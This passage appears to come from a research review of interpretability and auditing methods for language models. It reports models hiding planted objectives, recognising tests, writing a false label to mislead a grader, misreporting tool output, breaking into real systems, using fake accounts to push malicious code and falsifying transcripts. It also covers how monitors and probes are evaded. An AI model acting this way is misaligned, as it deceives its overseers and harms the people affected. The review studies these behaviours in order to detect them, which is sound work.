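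An oracle's correct answer may not show that the original model drew the same conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. The question can also suggest an answer. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names to explain a response about electronic locks.

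### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without a question to prompt it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The verbaliser receives one activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and computes an estimate of h. The training objective is to make the average reconstruction error as small as possible:

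L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The fraction of variance explained compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy.

Training starts with imitation, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads cut-off texts and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. This brings the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, the verbaliser writes explanations of new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those that give a smaller reconstruction error. Meanwhile,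 the reconstructor trains on the same explanations. The variance explained rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstruction objective does not reward explanations for being true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs without the imitation stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use that stage, and a penalty for drifting from its style, to keep the text in ordinary English. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning.

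Better reconstruction improves the content of the explanations only slightly. On classification questions about the text, a grader shown only the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83% after the imitation stage and 86% at the end of training.

An unprompted description has an advantage over an oracle's answer because no question hints at what it should say. But the verbaliser is a full language model, so it could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. Each activation also takes around 500 tokens to describe, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Most versions read activations from only one layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested six models trained to keep a secret word. They found that an autoencoder trained on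 layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

All three of the newer Anthropic methods have found signs that models choose a rhyme before they write the line that ends with it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the token that ends the preceding line, which is about a carrot. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the new line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder has no feature for the word.

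The Jacobian lens also showed Sonnet 4.5 planning a rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the next line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The replacement changed "coming" to "morning" as well as the rhyme, so the model was using the planned word to shape the rest of the line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Opus 4.6 and read the explanation for the token at the end of the line, which repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They edited it by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two activations, and the researchers added the difference, Δ, to the real one:

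h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. The plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt activation may be too inaccurate. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. The evidence that models use a planned rhyme is good, but it does not support the claim that the activation at one token determines the rhyme.

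Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the model more likely to say "mouse", even if it had no plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that gave a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference at one token of the formula. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than a random change of the same kind did. The edit had added no numbers to the text. However, the result was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

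### Answers in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on five such conversations. Its explanations mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt contained the word "vodka", but the references to Russian began before it, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

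Because the model reached this conclusion on so little evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but left the responses untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

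This result was useful even if some details of the explanations were wrong, because the readouts suggested where to look and anyone could then inspect the faulty data directly. Changing vodka to champagne rules out one trigger, but it does not test whether the model used the representation of Russian. Removing that representation and seeing whether the answer returned to English would test this directly. Retraining without the faulty pairs would test the explanation of where the habit came from.

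### False details in fluent explanations

The explanation that mentioned the rabbit also quoted a phrase about "my white jacket", which was not in the prompt, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. Such inventions are common. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

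*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model judge checked each claim in an explanation against the source text. In a separate test, the judge saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

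| Model studied | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column measures how often the explanations make claims that the source text doesn't support, which may not be false claims about the model's computation. For example, a correct statement about a rhyme that the model has not yet written could count as unsupported. But many of the errors are inventions. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell".

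The objective allows this because a false statement can still help the reconstructor. "Ellzell" is the wrong name, but it resembles the right one and may lead the reconstructor to nearly the right activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that users nevertheless rely mainly on the reconstruction score.

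The objective can also fail to reward true information. One example is an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that correctly narrows it to "east or west" halves the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess has the same expected squared error as with no explanation. Lek and colleagues, who give this example, propose instead rewarding an explanation for how well it helps a model remove noise from the activation. If a noisy copy points roughly east, "east or west" rules out north and south and improves the estimate. In tests on three models, this reward slowed the growth of unsupported claims during training and kept most of the gain in useful information.

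It is unclear whether more training makes explanations less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in Claude models, and that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and counting methods, but neither found that the standard training made false or unsupported claims less common.

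Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which a judge rewards claims it can confirm from the text and penalises those it can refute. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made the explanations vague. The judge also cannot check claims about what the model is computing, which are usually what a researcher wants to know about.

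Better explanations may not show what caused a model's answer either. Bazzani and Mossing collected wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, then removed the hint to find out which answers it had caused. They then had another model use the explanations to judge whether the hint had caused each answer. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, finding out requires changing the prompt and running the model again.

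## Tests of the tools on models with a known answer

An explanation of why a model chose a rhyme or answered in Russian can be plausible but wrong, and researchers usually cannot look up the true mechanism. Plausibility is weak evidence because the person labeling a feature or reading a graph has normally seen the text too, and could invent a sensible story from it alone. Researchers therefore build cases where they know the answer in advance. They train a model to have a secret and see whether an auditor finds it, or they apply a tool to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In very small networks, they can list every possible explanation and count how many pass the usual tests.

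### A model with a hidden motive

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a language model without knowing what hidden objective its developers had trained into it. Three teams found the objective. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an automated version with an AI agent as the auditor. They write that success in the early versions of the game depended crucially on access to the model's training data.

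The target is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained in two stages. In the first, its developers trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second, the developers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must show that the model has learned that these habits exploit documented errors in reward models, not just that it has the habits.

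The agent could chat with the target and, in some runs, use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the natural language autoencoder's explanations for that response, and found one that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the wider idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help in any version of the game.

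The gain over ordinary questioning is limited. Even the best of these agents failed in at least 85% of runs, and the autoencoder did not help them find significantly more of the odd habits. When the agents could search the early training text, which contained the fake study, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced mentions of individual biases but not of reward models.

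There are two further reasons for caution. The autoencoder began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned the fake study, and some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also widened the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

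A tool that works on one target may fail on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 targets from the open model Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. In another, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing in the expected test answers and presenting the result as a complete solution. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The stronger method explicitly penalised confessions.

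The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited every target 16 times with each tool. These are the overall success rates that the researchers report:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
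| A helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers given while the target's activations are shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Five others read or change activations, and their usefulness depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained with documents and the weaker method against confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with conversations and the same method, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by more than three percentage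 points. The hardest targets were trained with conversations and the stronger method, and on these no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. The benchmark did not include natural language autoencoders.

Averages hide some large effects. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. The count was higher still with activation oracles (14) and with two of the prompting tools (15 each).

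Agents can also fail to use a good clue from a tool. On the model that faked solutions to impossible problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked solutions. Shifting activations towards honesty did harm, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agents followed these false leads.

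Prompting is not always enough, however. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and could not do so with access only to the models' answers.

### Random networks and random features

The usual score for a sparse autoencoder measures how well its features can be labelled. A language model reads each feature's label and tries to pick out the tokens on which the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open language models, with the scores of those trained on copies of the same models with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models.

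The labels for the random networks may well be accurate. A network with random weights still assigns a given token the same starting vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that token. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. A high score can therefore reflect regularities in the text that the network passes along, so it is not evidence that the feature is part of a computation the model learned.

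Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. In random models, they still respond to only one or a few tokens. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess-playing models had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, so the difficulty of telling them apart is greatest when using the standard scores on larger language models.

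A 2026 follow-up made the features random instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they froze one part at random values or let it move only slightly from a random start. On activations from two open language models, the results were close:

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
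|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions still learn a good deal, which weakens the comparison. Training sets everything except the frozen part, and the features allowed to move slightly could turn by up to 37 degrees. The experiment does show that these scores barely fall when much of the dictionary is arbitrary.

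Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each design exactly the right number of features to find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which is worrying for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour. When all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered only 3 out of 3,200.

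### Simple probes as the baseline

A tool can fail these checks and still be useful, so researchers have also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the detector's training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which need far less compute. In 2025 the team announced that, partly because of this result, it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

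*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. They had also seemed promising for spotting poor data and misleading correlations, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that some future form of the tool may prove useful even if current ones are not.

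Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can reveal something that nobody thought to look for, so its defenders can argue that detection is the wrong test. The audit of the model with views on AI regulation supports this argument, since the features pointed to the right topic. But the prompting tools in the same benchmark pointed to it more often, and they didn't require access to the model's activations.

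### Many explanations of one small network

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different explanation may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the "exclusive or" of two inputs, a and b. A network could compute this from simpler steps in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both a and b" or "a without b, or b without a". They wanted to know which of these the network uses, and in which neurons.

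The network is so small that they could check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that give the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logical step, such as "a or b", that fit its activations on all the test data. The average circuit had about 536 such readings, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when changed. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places that fit perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

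As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest reading did not narrow them to one either. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

Language models are very different from these networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might shrink at scale. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) provides some evidence on this. The study used pre-trained language models from three families and tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that appeared to produce their answers. Alternative groups that could also produce the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident.

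Two explanations that both predict a model's behaviour and let someone change it may be equally useful for some purposes. The difference matters when they disagree about untested cases. Suppose a model wrongly answers a request with `sorted(set(xs))`. One explanation is that it interprets the request as asking for a list without duplicates. Another is that it copies a common pattern whenever the word "sort" appears. Both fit the faulty answer, but they predict different answers if the user adds that duplicates must stay.

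### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

To test whether a language model uses a proposed algorithm, researchers usually swap values inside the model. Suppose a text introduces Juana and Kristi, in that order, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". A possible algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other person. Researchers find the part of the activation that seems to hold this record and replace it with the same part from a text where the giver was named first. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer changes to "Kristi". The algorithm's score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

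To find the relevant part of the activation, researchers train a mapping, usually linear, that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer.

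The result holds under these conditions because, if every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough mapping can determine the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm's record should be, and choose an activation that leads to the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with the two names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, it came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The flexible mapping failed on names that were not in its training texts, so testing with new names is an easy way to catch some false matches.

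### Assumptions that make an explanation unique

Restricting the mapping to linear functions blocks the proof, but then the conclusion depends on the model storing its information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody then knew of a large pre-trained language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear storage in small networks trained on artificial tasks. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear mappings can connect unrelated features so that they imitate the expected variable. For example, the gender of a sentence's subject can appear to control whether its verb is singular or plural. The stricter mappings that avoid this can miss real variables on harder tasks.

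Another remedy is to require the explanation to predict the results of more experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right answer on every input, and so does a circuit with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one does not help. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both components predicts all the results. Someone who has not run these experiments should report that either path is enough, rather than pick one.

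An explanation also needs a stated level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit trivially explains itself, and that grouping its steps more or less coarsely gives other explanations. It makes sense to ask for the one true explanation only after fixing the level of detail.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions, which they often leave unstated. It lists those behind experiments that replace activations: that the chosen components include every path to the behaviour, that the replacement does not switch on a path the model normally leaves unused, and that the measured output reflects the property in question. A well-known study of how GPT-2 handles sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi did not say whether the circuit it found contained every path. Testing every path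 in a large model is infeasible, so experiments usually don't fully support claims to have found *the* mechanism.

### When an audit finds nothing

Planted behaviours let auditors estimate how often a method misses, which they otherwise cannot do. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22%, the average across tools on the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to about 8%. Repeating the audit may not help much, because a method that cannot detect a certain behaviour will miss it every time. Agents with plain chat almost never found one AuditBench behaviour, praising work only when the user was an Anthropic researcher, and none of the tools that use activations helped.

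The estimates may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because they planted each behaviour with a short extra round of training, which changes a small and readable part of the model's representations. A trait that emerges over the whole of ordinary training could be more spread out. But they also trained their models to resist confessing, which could make them harder to audit than a model that has a bad habit but no such training. Success rates differ widely between their training methods, and nobody knows which method best resembles the problems of future models.

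The agents in both automated tests also knew that there was something to find, which real auditors do not know. A test in which every model has a problem cannot measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. False alarms are at least easier to deal with than misses, because an auditor who suspects a specific behaviour can try to provoke it and see whether it appears.

A clean result is hardest to interpret when the tool may be unable, even in principle, to detect the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some of its own information into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour. Their autoencoder's output might then never include that information. If the cryptographic assumptions behind Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem hold, some planted behaviours would be undetectable by any efficient audit.

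## Interpretability in the auditing and monitoring of deployed models

Developers also use interpretability tools on models that they are about to release or already run. Nobody has planted a behaviour in these models, so researchers have no known answer to check a tool's findings against. They have to confirm the findings in other ways, such as changing the prompt or the activations, or searching the training data, as Anthropic did when it traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to mismatched training examples.

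### When a model recognises a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it wrote that it suspected it was being tested. It might have behaved well only because of that suspicion.

The researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then shifted its activations away from the "fictional" side. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the model then mentioned tests less often, and that it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios with some versions of the shift, though in only 0 to 5% with most. Shifts in random directions had neither effect, so the misbehavior probably did not come from general damage to the model.

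Researchers disagree about why recognising the test improved the model's behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and points out that even the shifted model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. Both accounts fit the figures, but the experiment does show that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because it requires the model's weights.

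### Suspicions that the model does not write down

Opus 4.6 could suspect it was being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activations into text, produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

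Nobody can directly check such readouts against what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they rise and fall when they should. From each transcript, they took the explanations for 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as "test-aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

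The first check compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For the second check, the researchers shifted the activations towards or away from test awareness, and the share of flagged transcripts moved the same way. For the third, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

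This is good evidence that the readouts track something real, but the percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled, so they don't estimate how often the model suspects a test. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, the method would flag about 40% of transcripts. The method can also miss suspicions. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than the written reasoning did, and even the explanations for tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that linear probes might work as well.

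### A misreported result and a false label

During the same audit, Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one test, a user asked it to use a code tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A coding agent that did this could misreport the results of its own tests.

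The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later gave that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. When it answered, it attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own.

The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph does not test that conclusion, because it shows only where the number came from. Anthropic also withheld the full instructions, disclosing only that they described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons and told the model to report results accurately.

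A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview looks more like deceit. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shorthand. It used one anyway and wrote `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. According to the autoencoder's explanations, the model was thinking about the grader and treated the line as a trick to mislead them. The script shows that the label is false, but the evidence for the motive is weaker because it comes from those explanations. The follow-up experiment, in which editing "reward" to "penalty" changed a model's answers, used Opus 4.6 and a toy task.

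### Investigations of real incidents

In 2026 several models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Whether Claude knowingly attacked real systems depends on whether it still believed they were simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weaknesses in the company's operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

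Anthropic found the incidents mostly by searching text. It first had agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

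A fifth incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one, it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment offers a way to investigate this.

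Investigators who have only text may be unable to tell whether it has been falsified. In July 2026, in OpenAI's largest incident, the company's agents escaped from a security benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their evidence was a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. It could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

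METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its researchers could not either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running at the time.

### Why written reasoning may reveal less

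Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best when the model has to write out steps to solve a problem. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long problem can force it to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model that has to write "17 × 24 = 408" before it can add 83 leaves a record of its method. If it can do both steps internally, it can write the answer alone, or give an explanation that doesn't match how it got the answer.

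Newer models seem to rely less on written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude finding covers only what the model can do without written reasoning, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 omits important steps when it does write its reasoning out. But an overseer can no longer assume that a hard task will force the model to reveal its plan in writing.

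### Monitors that read activations

Activations are a second source of evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. He cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their autoencoder too computationally intensive to apply to every token of a large training run, but probes need far less computation. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, September 2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and describes probes that detect the signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

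Serious misconduct is rare, so false alarms are a problem for any monitor. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains sabotage, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among 10 million transcripts, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine, so a slower, more careful method would have to check the alerts. Anyone judging a production monitor would need to know both error rates and which behaviours they apply to.

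Models might also learn to evade monitors. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training. Even an unreliable monitor can help if it fails on different cases from the others. If a text monitor misses 20% of cases, adding an activation monitor that independently misses half reduces the share that escapes both to 10%. The share stays at 20% if the activation monitor catches none of the cases that the text monitor misses.

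### Two teams change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations and had learned little from it. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before the autoencoders became useful. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as the comparison with linear probes, and concluded that sparse autoencoders are better at suggesting unexpected hypotheses than at detecting a known concept.

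Nanda and colleagues now start from a goal, such as stopping a model from believing it is being tested, and choose a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. They allow exploratory work but try to find such a task after about two weeks. Their leading example is Sonnet 4.5, where a difference between activations on a few prompts proved useful even though no one understood the model's mechanism. They say near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but they do not claim that it is useless or that others should stop pursuing it.

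Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey describes a move from trying to explain networks fully to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has proved tractable. He also cites the decline of written reasoning as evidence and a run of incidents that need explaining, both of which were less pressing when DeepMind's team made its announcement. The team now concentrates on detecting misconduct that a model does not verbalise and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

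### The case for complete explanations

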